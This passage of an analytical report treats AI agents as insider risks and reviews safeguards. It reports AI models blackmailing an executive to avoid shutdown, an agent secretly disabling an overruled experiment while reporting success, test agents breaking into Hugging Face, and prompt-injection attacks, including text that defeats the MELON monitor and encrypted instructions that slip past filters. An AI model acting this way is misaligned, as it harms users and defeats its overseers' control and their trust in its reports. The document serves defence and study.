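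Senior officials can also put sensitive material into public chatbots. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The director had a temporary exception from the Department of Homeland Security to use it, which shows how people can mistake permission to use a tool for permission to put anything into it.

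### Help with getting round a rule

An assistant can also help an employee get around a restriction. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an employee who wanted information from the company's internal documents on Confluence. The assistant's official connection appeared to block access, so the employee asked whether creating an API token would provide another way in. The assistant confirmed that it worked.

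NordLayer, a security company, supplied the case and says its product AI Scout uncovered it. TechRadar doesn't name the employer, so outsiders can't check what the restriction was meant to cover or whether the employee knew about it. In MITRE's terms, the employee made a mistake if they thought the connection was broken, but was negligent if they knew the rule and bypassed it for convenience.

The case is still plausible, because neither the employee nor the assistant needs unusual ability. Without an assistant, an employee who doesn't know what an API token is would probably have to ask the IT department, and someone there could explain why the pages were off limits. An assistant can supply the technical knowledge even if it has no information about the reason for the rule.

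A dishonest insider can also get help from an AI agent. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested agents for misconduct in simulated companies. In one simulation, the founder of a failing startup had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to hide it from investors. An agent running GPT-5.5 sent 11 investors a misleading notice, although a lawyer had left a note in the files to wait for her approval. It then drafted a reply to a suspicious investor that left out the payment, and deleted the payment from the accounts at the founder's request. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting.

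A bookkeeper might have done the same under pressure, but the founder would have needed to find a willing one, who could later have talked to the investors. The software doesn't always comply either. In another run, GPT-5.5 identified the notice as misleading and refused to send it. In a third, it sent the notice, then found stronger evidence and warned the lawyer and the investors, even after the founder had told it to stop. That may have been the right outcome for the investors, but an employer couldn't be comfortable with software that sends confidential files to outsiders whenever it concludes, perhaps wrongly, that its user is a crook.

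### Is the software an insider too?

*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 paper by Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, proposed treating software as an insider. It defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Martin and Mercer argue that this definition fits AI if "person" is changed to "entity". An organisation trusts an assistant, as it does an employee, by giving it access to things of value, and experience with human insiders could help the organisation manage the risk. Martin and Mercer had few real cases to cite, one of which involved a robot that had "kidnapped" 12 other robots.

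*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar argument to the US government. The official definition has two parts, authorised access and harmful action, and neither depends on malice. AI models now work on classified military networks, and in tests they have leaked information, sabotaged work and lied about it. But most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so a programme set up to monitor staff may never monitor the software. Pistillo and colleagues call this a coverage gap.

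CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, but two news accounts of the revision still describe insiders as people and AI as a tool or target. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the new AI material covers AI used to manipulate or deceive. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) describes a wider scope that includes employees who poison a model's training data or put company secrets into unapproved tools. Rex Booth of SailPoint, which sells security products, told SecureWorld that insiders now include AI agents.

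The objection to calling software an insider is that the word suggests motives. Someone who "betrays trust" understood a duty and broke it. A manager who thinks of an assistant this way may look for disloyalty when the problem is a badly written prompt or a file with the wrong permissions. MITRE's complaint about the word "negligent" also applies, since a label that assigns blame can lead to the wrong remedy. Disciplining an assistant for leaking a password would be pointless, and retraining it is usually up to the vendor.

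*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "insider threats" for people and classes harmful acts by models as "autonomous AI misbehavior", but it assesses both by means, motive and opportunity. Evidence of a model's "motive" includes its behaviour in tests that tempt it to misbehave, so the word doesn't have to imply feelings. The paper also cites the EU's code of practice for AI companies, which, by contrast, counts sabotage by models as an insider threat.

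The word "insider" fits an AI agent best when describing its access. Whoever approves an account should ask what harm its holder could do, and the answer is much the same for a clerk and an agent with the same permissions. But people and software may cause the same damage for different reasons, and an organisation can detect and stop them in different ways, so Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the two risks "functionally indistinguishable".

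### Careless and compromised software

TechRadar's second case from NordLayer shows how software might act as a careless insider. A quality engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes. The project's instructions directed it to a settings file for one access token. That file also contained passwords for live systems, a token for the personnel system and login details for a reporting service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the file's contents went to an outside AI service.

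In one session the file was missing, so the assistant retrieved all the settings stored on the computer, which exposed more passwords. Its output then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the passwords.

A careful employee would probably have copied the one token and closed the file. But people had put all those secrets in one place and directed the assistant to it, so part of the carelessness was theirs. Repeating the mistake is more typical of software. A new engineer who made this mistake and was told about it would be unlikely to make it nine more times, but an assistant without stored notes easily could. The acknowledgement written in one session had no effect on the next.

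A software insider is compromised when an outsider gets it to act against its owner, as in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot. A person is compromised in a similar way when a criminal deceives them or steals their password.

### Harm without an outside attacker

The category of malicious insider is the hardest to apply to software. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment Anthropic published in June 2025 on what it called agentic misalignment, meaning harmful action that a model chooses, without being asked, while pursuing a goal.

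Researchers gave each model access to a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down at five that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. The researchers tested whether the model would use the affair to prevent the shutdown. VentureBeat quotes one message in which a model threatened to tell the board about the affair unless the executive cancelled the "5pm wipe".

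According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96% of test runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme version of the test, the models could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

Anthropic was the first to criticize the test as contrived, and called the lethal version "extremely contrived". FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* quotes the researchers' explanation that the models turned to harm when "we closed off ethical options". An office assistant will rarely find a scandal and its own shutdown notice in the same inbox, with no acceptable way to object, so the 96% rate in that situation is almost no guide to how often assistants blackmail people in real offices.

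The test does show that the models could devise a threat and send it when the situation favoured doing so. Employees also do most of their harm in unusual situations, and CISA's revised guide has a section on the period around an involuntary dismissal. If most job applicants said in an interview that they would blackmail their manager to avoid dismissal, an employer would want to know more, even if the question was far-fetched.

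Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the same test. Anthropic now thinks the main cause of the earlier blackmail was a gap in its training. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 used ordinary chats, which did little to prepare a model for using tools on its own.

The first fix Anthropic describes was to train a model on examples in which it resisted temptations very similar to those in the test. This lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also included reasoning about values, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the user faced a dilemma and the model only gave advice, worked just as well. This is encouraging because training so unlike the test is less likely to have taught the model merely to pass it.

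However, Anthropic was testing its own products and had been working to pass this test, so good results may not carry over to other situations. Training its Sonnet 4.5 model on artificial temptations brought the model's blackmail rate close to zero, but in very different situations it still misbehaved much more often than later models. Anthropic accepts that its methods can't yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action in some circumstances.

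### New tests find new failures

Lynch and colleagues, some of whom work for Anthropic, therefore looked for failures outside the blackmail test. In one simulation, set in an AI company's research team, the project leader had overruled the agent's objection to an experiment. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment so that it had no effect, then reported that the experiment had completed successfully. It admitted the change only when the leader asked about it directly.

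Each of 12 models went through this simulation 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised change once. The other ten models never hid one in 200 runs, but many of them stopped or changed the experiment without permission and told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of its 20 runs. An employee who openly blocks a project is disobedient, but the employer knows about it and can overrule them.

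Twenty runs can't establish that a model is safe. If a failure never occurs in n runs, the usual 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) has an upper limit of

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

which is about 16% for n = 20. A model with a spotless record here could still hide its sabotage in one run out of six or so. The test also exaggerates Gemini's relative weakness, because the researchers had developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini and keeping what worked. And in 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output mentioned that the situation might be a test. It is hard to say whether a model that suspects a test behaves better or worse than it would at work.

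Lynch and colleagues also mention one incident outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a free charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent running on OpenClaw. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting the code. It wasn't an insider, because it had no privileged access to the project, but its conduct resembled that of the models in the blackmail test.

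### The Hugging Face incident

A far more serious case followed in July 2026, when some of the agents OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

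According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company realised on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. This was a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

The agents were ordinary intruders to Hugging Face but insiders to OpenAI, which had given them computers and a task. They went far beyond what OpenAI had authorised, and no outside attacker had hijacked them. The incident partly counters the complaint that harmful autonomous action happens only in contrived scenarios. But it also happened in a test that called for hacking, so it isn't evidence that an assistant used to arrange meetings would break into other companies.

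### How human and software insiders differ

CISA lists the usual motives of malicious employees as personal gain and grievances, such as a missed promotion or a dismissal. An AI assistant has no salary or career. In the cases above, assistants caused harm by pursuing a goal, avoiding a shutdown or acting on an objection to the work. It is useful for an employer to distinguish a model that failed to recognise the harm from one that recognised it and went ahead, since, as Lynch and colleagues point out, these need different safeguards. A model's written reasoning gives some evidence of which occurred, but it may not reflect what produced the action.

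Malicious employees often give some warning. DISA's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2024 Insider Threat*, a training course for US defence staff, cites a report in which 80% of known American spies had shown behaviour that raised security concerns, and 25% had been through a life crisis. That sounds more useful than it is, because many loyal people have crises and odd habits too. Suppose that one employee in 10,000 is a spy, that 80% of spies show warning signs, and that 5% of loyal employees do. The chance that an employee with warning signs is a spy is then

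(0.0001 × 0.8) / (0.0001 × 0.8 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0016

or about one in 600. For software, Martin and Mercer think it is even harder to know what to look for, and they expect AI insiders to be harder to find than human ones. The second point is a prediction, and the evidence so far is mixed. Gemini hid its changes, but the other models that interfered nearly always disclosed it. An employer can also put a copy of an agent through the same temptation 20 times and read everything it wrote, which nobody can do with an employee.

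A software agent can do damage much faster than a human insider. Someone who spends two minutes on each file can look through 240 in a working day, while an agent that spends two seconds on each can get through the same number in eight minutes. Security Today reports that CISA's guide cites an average of 81 days to contain an insider incident, a figure from research on organisations whose insiders were mostly people. A response that slow could give an agent time to copy, many times over, everything it can open.

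Human insiders can still do more in the physical world than these systems can. CISA's list of insider threats includes violence, and an employee can hold a door open for a thief or damage a machine by hand. Joan's assistant can't do either, though it could email someone the door code. Martin and Mercer note that software can also act through industrial control systems, and that robots are reducing the difference.

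An employee who wants accomplices has to recruit them, and anyone they approach might report them. If they approach ten colleagues, each with an independent 20% chance of reporting them, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Copies of an agent may need no persuading, because they share the same training and often the same instructions. But they don't always act together. By METR's count, about 500 of the agents in OpenAI's test took no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

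Removing an assistant also differs from removing an employee. When Joan leaves, the firm can close her accounts, but she still knows its prices and clients, which is why CISA and NPSA count former employees as insiders. An assistant loses access to the firm's systems once the firm cancels its tokens, and the model normally retains nothing from the job except what the application or vendor has stored. Finding everything to remove is harder, because the assistant may have saved notes, created its own tokens or scheduled tasks to run later, and other employees may have connected copies that the firm doesn't know about. If the firm reinstalls the same model with the same instructions and access, it can expect the same behaviour.

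## Which safeguards designed for employees also work on software?

Tarn Lane can't be sure that Joan Petrie will never make a mistake or take a bribe, so it has rules that limit the harm any one employee can do. Most of these rules have a counterpart for software, but some counterparts work much better than others. A locked folder keeps out any person or program without the key, but software has no job it wants to keep, so the threat of dismissal doesn't work on it.

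| Safeguard | Why it works on people | Counterpart for software | Does it still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Past conduct is some guide to future conduct | Testing before use | Partly, until the model or its instructions change |
| Least privilege | Nobody can misuse access they don't have | Narrow, short-lived permissions | Yes |
| Monitoring | Unusual behaviour stands out | Logs of tool calls, automatic alerts | Partly, because agents have less of a routine |
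| Removal of access | A former employee can't log in | Cancelling the agent's credentials | Yes, if the firm knows about all of them |
| Separation of duties | A thief needs an accomplice | Splitting a task between agents | Only if the agents fail in different ways |
| Second approval | Another person may spot the problem | A person confirms the action | Weakly, if people approve out of habit |
| Discipline and liability | People fear the consequences | None for the program itself | Only through the people responsible for it |

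### Vetting

An employer checks an applicant's references and perhaps their criminal record, because people who behaved well in earlier jobs usually continue to. A firm can test an assistant much more thoroughly, for example by sending a test copy a thousand fake invoices overnight. The results would apply to every copy with the same model, instructions and tools.

Those results can go out of date quickly, though. Joan will be much the same person next year, but a supplier can replace the model behind an assistant in a routine update. In Litvak's phishing tests, changing the system prompt was enough to make a careful model careless. A firm therefore has to repeat its tests after every change to the model or the prompt, and it needs the supplier to announce updates.

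### Least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that each user or program gets only the access its task needs. Without access to the payroll folder, neither an employee nor an assistant can leak its contents, whether through malice, carelessness or a caller's lies.

Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because it is difficult to work out what access a task needs. Employers often give people too much access, with little harm because most employees use only a small part of it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that agents are less predictable. An agent with a broad goal may try several routes to it, use data nobody expected it to use, and delete an entire dataset. It may also find forgotten credentials that give it further access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft for NIST by Booth, Fisher and colleagues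 (2026), asks how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need to take, but leaves the question open.

Granting permissions for a task instead of a job partly solves this problem. An IT department couldn't change Joan's permissions for each new task, but software can do this for an assistant in a fraction of a second. Tuesday's task required reading that day's mail and that week's calendar, fetching a web page and creating one meeting. A token limited to those actions could expire after ten minutes, and it wouldn't let the assistant send mail or read messages from 2023. Someone who steals a year-long token at a random moment has an average of six months to use it, compared with five minutes for a ten-minute token.

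A stranger could still misuse the narrow token during those ten minutes, for example by sending an email that gets the agent to put private details into the meeting notes. The servers also have to check the agent's permissions each time it uses them. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a guide from the access-control company Permit.io, discusses a warning from the US National Security Agency about systems that check only when an agent starts. In such systems, an attacker can exploit permissions that should have lapsed. Constant checking has a drawback too, because if the checking service breaks down, the firm must either stop its agents or let them run unchecked.

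### Giving an agent its own identity

Joan's assistant uses her access token, so the calendar server's log has entries such as "Joan Petrie created a meeting, 10:04". The entry would be the same if Joan had created the meeting herself, if the assistant had misread her request, or if a sentence in a stranger's email had caused the tool call. Her employer might blame Joan for something she never asked for. A dishonest employee could also do something harmful and blame the assistant.

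Non-repudiation means that whoever took an action can't plausibly deny it later. NIST warns that organisations lose it when employees give agents their passwords or run agents under their own user accounts. Many programmers like running agents this way because it is convenient, but the agent can then do almost anything the programmer can.

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it. The log entry could then read "Assistant 4, acting for Joan Petrie, created a meeting, task 311". This separates the assistant's actions from Joan's and shows whose authority it was using, but it doesn't show which text in the context window led to the tool call. To find out, the firm would also have to record the text the model had received and where that text came from. Booth and colleagues list this kind of record as a topic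 for NIST's project.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, like a hotel key card. People often leave them in settings files and logs, where a thief or another agent may find them. A safer design adds a private key that stays on the agent's machine and signs each request. The server rejects the token unless the signature is valid, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

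Much of this technology is older than current agents. OAuth, a standard for giving one application limited access to another, supports short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, and MCP connectors already rely on it. Another standard, SPIFFE, gives running programs identities that other software can verify.

### Official guidance in 2026

Official guidance on agent identity is still incomplete. NIST's February 2026 draft consisted mostly of questions and received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. In March the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published the first version of its own guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). That month, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a common login standard, told NIST that the identity systems agents depend on are "still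 maturing".

In September, NIST and CISA finished their guidelines on protecting tokens. The guidelines cover how long tokens should last, how to cancel them and what to log, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). They are mainly for federal agencies and cloud companies, and they apply to tokens used by both people and software. They cite an attack in which foreign intruders used forged tokens to steal more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

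The most specific guidance on agents is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a list of ten principles that NIST published on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's summary, an agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to cancel. People should be involved when the stakes are high. The agent must not be able to alter the record of its actions, and the rules on what it may do should be separate from the model's choice of what to try.

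NIST acknowledges that existing standards and products don't yet meet all ten principles. It plans to publish a practice guide with worked examples. For now, Tarn Lane could use the principles as a list of questions for its supplier. The principles may be less help with an agent that belongs to Fenwick Homes, because the February draft left untrusted agents from outside an organisation out of the project's initial scope.

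### Monitoring and removing access

Unusual volume alone is a poor warning sign for an agent. A bank may notice if a clerk who normally opens thirty customer files a day opens three thousand, but an agent's workload can change that much because someone has asked a different question. However, the application can record every tool call and the request that preceded it, which gives a far more complete record than an employer has of a person's work. The agent needs its own account, or its activity will be mixed up with that of the person using it.

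An agent that can edit its log could erase evidence of its actions. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, recommends keeping logs out of the agent's reach. Parnes, who co-founded a security company, cites incidents that took 72 and 84 days to come to light or reach the people affected. Because agents work fast, an alert should suspend the agent automatically and let a person investigate afterwards.

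In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down and confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work. Parnes objects that the practices leave out identity, though they do refer to the September guidelines on tokens.

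If an assistant logs in with Joan's password, the firm can't lock it out without changing her password. If the assistant has its own account, the firm can cancel its access without affecting hers. Cancelling a token may not take effect immediately, because some servers check only its signature and expiry date. On those servers, a cancelled token keeps working until it expires, which is another reason to use short-lived tokens. If the assistant has passed some of its access to other agents, the firm has to cancel that as well.

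### Separation of duties

In many firms, one employee enters an invoice and another releases the payment. A dishonest clerk then needs an accomplice, and a fake invoice has to get past two people. If each misses 5% of fake invoices, independently of the other, both will miss only 0.25% of them.

Replacing both employees with copies of one model removes much of this protection, because the copies share weaknesses. If each misses a fake with probability p, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, the chance that both miss it is

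p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

With p = 5% and ρ = 0.5, this is about 2.6%, ten times the rate for independent checkers. If ρ = 1, the second copy adds nothing.

Using different models may help, because they can fail on different wordings. In *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)*, Wessner, Meuser and colleagues (2026) tested how well models turn help-desk requests into formal access rules. They ran one request a hundred times in each of two wordings. GPT-4.1 got 99% right with the first wording and 38% with the second, while Qwen3.5 got 20% and 78%. But they tested only one request that wasn't an attack, and some attacks work on models from several makers.

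A firm can strengthen the separation by dividing access as well as work. If the agent that reads outside mail can't make payments, and the agent that makes payments never sees outside mail, an attacker has a harder job even if both agents run on the same model.

### Do people notice when their agent has turned against them?

A second person can catch a mistake by looking at a decision afresh. For an agent, the obvious second person is its user, who can check its work or approve its actions. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users notice when an attacker has compromised their agent.

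The researchers recruited 303 people online, most of whom used AI often. About 39% had IT or technical jobs. Each person did three of nine tasks with an agent, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, and every task contained an attack. In the email task, a malicious email got the agent to send out private information and delete the evidence. They later asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

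Each participant got one of three kinds of warning:

| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| A single notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder with every response from the agent | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task after suspicious output | 25.0% |

Even fewer participants could correctly describe the attack. Only 2.7% of those who saw the single notice did so, compared with apparently 17.2% of those who saw the alert. Technical experts did slightly worse than other participants, but the difference could be due to chance. One participant said, "I only checked the first few things", and trusted the agent once those were right.

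The interrupting alert helped most when the work was easy to check. It raised the share of people who noticed the attack from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters, but only from 9.3% to 15% for email. Some people who missed the attack trusted the system more after seeing warnings, which they took as a sign of a careful product. A real system could show such an alert only if it had already detected something suspicious.

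The exact percentages are uncertain because the paper gives the sizes of its three groups as about 100 people each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. It also counts 85 people, or 28%, as having noticed an attack, so the lower rates are probably shares of tasks, not of people. The participants had less at stake than Joan would and didn't know the people in the emails. They also reviewed the agent's work without having to approve each action, so the study is only indirect evidence about approvals.

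Approvals can also lead to what NIST calls consent fatigue. Criminals who have stolen a password sometimes send the owner one login prompt after another until the owner taps "approve" to make the prompts stop. A user whose agent constantly asks for permission can similarly get into the habit of approving requests just to dismiss them. If Joan's assistant made 40 requests a day and one in 10,000 was malicious, she would see about one malicious request in a working year.

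The firm could ask Joan to approve only actions that send something out or can't be undone. It could also let her approve a plan for the whole task at once. Either way, the approval box should show the actual recipient and content from the tool call, because the model's description could be wrong. Users should also be wary of an agent's requests for information. NIST warns that an agent may ask for a password through the same channel as ordinary questions.

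### Checking a rule instead of a conversation

Wessner and colleagues propose a more limited job for the human reviewer. Suppose a researcher in a university's IoT lab writes to the help desk, "I need to do experiments with the robot arm."

1. A language model looks up the researcher and the available services, then writes a formal rule that allows user 101 to connect to service 107, the arm's controller.
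2. Ordinary code checks the rule's format and works out which lists of permitted connections would have to change.
3. The people in charge of access at the IoT lab and at the robotics lab each approve or reject the change to their own list.

If Out(a) is the set of connections that lab a lets its members make, and In(b) is the set that lab b accepts, the system allows a connection r from a to b only when

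r ∈ Out(a) and r ∈ In(b)

The model can't change anyone's access by itself. Each reviewer sees a short rule about a lab they know, and a mistaken approval affects at most two lists. This arrangement combines a second approval with separation of duties.

The reviewers would still have errors to catch. On 450 invented requests, the 17 models wrote the correct rule between 24.2% and 96.9% of the time. Accuracy rose to as much as 98.7% when the system first filtered out irrelevant parts of the network. When a technician asked to connect from his own PC, GPT-4.1 left out the restriction to that PC in 60 of 100 runs. That error would be easy to miss because the rule names the right person and service, even though it gives him more access than he asked for.

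Wessner and colleagues didn't test malicious requests or measure how well people review the rules. They argue that a malicious request is no more dangerous with their design than at an ordinary help desk, because a person makes the decision either way. Li and colleagues' results suggest that human review isn't very reassuring, although a short rule is easier to check than an agent's work. The design also takes the requester's identity as given, so it wouldn't have stopped the callers in the Clorox case once they had an employee's password.

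### Discipline and legal responsibility

Punishment deters people who have something to lose. Suppose a theft would gain an employee G, and there is a probability q that the firm catches them and they lose L, which might be their job or their freedom. An employee who weighs this up will be deterred if

q · L > G

An agent has no comparable L, and if the firm switches it off, another copy can take over. Warning the agent about the consequences is a poor substitute. In *ScamWorld*, agents kept paying scammers after being told that the money was real.

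The responsibility therefore falls on people and companies. Air Canada tried to avoid it in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. He bought two flights for $1,630.36. The airline then refused the refund because its policy didn't allow claims after travel, which was explained on a page linked in the chatbot's answer.

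Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers didn't have to check one part of it against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

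The case is a limited guide to how a dispute over an agent would be decided. Business Law Today notes that the ruling isn't a court decision. The case concerned a false statement, not an action such as sending a file, and Air Canada didn't explain what kind of chatbot it used. The lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Rivers based liability on Air Canada's failure to take reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot properly might have a better defence.

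California has since barred a similar excuse. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still use other defences, such as disputing that the system caused the harm.

If Tarn Lane's assistant sent a client's survey to a stranger, the client would probably hold the firm responsible. The firm might then try to recover the money from its supplier, much as Clorox is suing Cognizant, and the result would depend partly on their contract. The risk of liability gives the managers who approve the assistant's access a reason to limit it. But if the assistant has been using Joan's access token, the firm may have trouble showing which actions were hers and which were the software's.

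## How much protection do technical defences give?

Suppose someone emails Tarn Lane's assistant and asks it to forward the Fenwick survey to a private address. The firm can try to stop the model from following the email, for example with a filter or better training. It can also assume that the model will sometimes follow such an email, and set up the assistant so that the survey can't leave anyway. If the firm receives n attacks a year, each succeeds with probability p, and a successful one costs L on average, the expected yearly loss is

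n · p · L

Filters and training reduce p. Limits on what the assistant can do mainly reduce L.

### Filters

A filter is usually a small language model that checks the main model's input or output. Its developers train it on ordinary messages and known attacks. It scores each new text, and the application blocks any that score above a threshold. A firm can add a filter without changing the main model, which is convenient because most firms can't retrain the models they buy.

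Lowering a filter's detection threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless emails. Suppose an email assistant reads 2,000 outside emails a month, two of which are attacks, and its filter catches 90% of attacks but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless emails. In an average month, the filter blocks 1.8 attacks and about 20 harmless emails. A user who has to release the harmless ones by hand will soon expect every blocked email to be harmless.

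A filter can also miss text that the main model can understand. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes an attack on the AI assistant Grok by Rony Utevsky of the security firm Adversa. A web page contained encrypted instructions and the key to decrypt them. A filter that scans the text without decrypting it finds only meaningless characters, but Grok decrypted the instructions while summarising the page and followed them, sending the user's personal data to a web address the attacker controlled. Grok's developer had known about the flaw since June, and the attack still worked in August.

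### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers put attacks into the model's training tasks and reward it for completing the user's task anyway. The simplest version uses a fixed collection of attacks. A stronger version keeps searching for new ones as the model improves. It looks for the model parameters θ that minimise

E [ max loss(θ, x, a) ], with the maximum taken over every a in A

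Here x is an ordinary task, E is the average over such tasks, a is a piece of planted text, and A is the set of attacks the search can find. The loss is high when the model follows the attack. Because of the maximum, the model always trains against the worst attack found so far. But this training protects only against attacks in A, and someone may think of one that the search would never have found.

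OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing with each other. The company used this approach for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injections that OpenAI's model resisted in internal tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The test attacks came from the same GPT-Red programme that supplied the training, so Astra may do worse against attackers who work differently. The remaining 0.21% also matters when attempts take little effort. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 500 would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

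Training agents on more attacks can make them easier to hijack, according to research reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026). A collection of thousands of attacks may mostly contain one attack in different words.

### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test a new defence on a published list of attacks that worked on some earlier system but that nobody has adapted to the new one. A real attacker who fails would try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could change their approach after failing. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

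Their automated attacks work in a loop. A program generates attack texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the best texts to write the next batch. In one version, a language model suggests changes to the most successful texts. In another, the attacking model is retrained on the scores, much as GPT-Red was. The researchers also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked the systems by hand.

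| Defence | Method | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| RPO* | Adds an optimised warning to the prompt | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers* | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
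| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the tool calls | 76–95% |

The two defences marked with an asterisk are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers for themselves. Each defence had its own test, so the table is useful for comparing fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defence, but it can't show which defence is best. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

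Attackers beat the defence MELON more often when they knew how it worked. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise, and treats any tool call that occurs in both runs as a sign of injection. The automated search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this method. Once the attackers knew the method, they wrote text instructing the model to behave well whenever it was only summarising, and their success rate rose to 95%.

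The attack texts that got past the filters often looked like routine office messages. One claimed that company policy required deleting a certain file whenever a meeting was moved. A filter can't block sentences like that without also blocking a lot of real business mail.

These results show what a well-equipped attacker can eventually find. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out how much effort the search takes, so a 95% success rate doesn't mean that 95 of the first 100 emails would work. The attacks on the filters also used each filter's confidence score, which someone emailing Tarn Lane wouldn't normally see. The human contestants needed less help. In a selected group of tests, at least one of them succeeded on every test, while the automated search succeeded on 69%.

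Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Most planted text researchers have found on the web is unsophisticated. Microsoft continues to use Spotlighting as one of several layers of defence, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

### How the newest models do

The models in those tests are now old, and newer ones resist injection much better, but they still fail when enough people try. In spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents in a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, and more than 62,000 succeeded, according to The Decoder. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a later contest limited to indirect injection, in which attackers had to hijack an agent without its user noticing. In that contest, 464 people made more than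 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once (Dziemian 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

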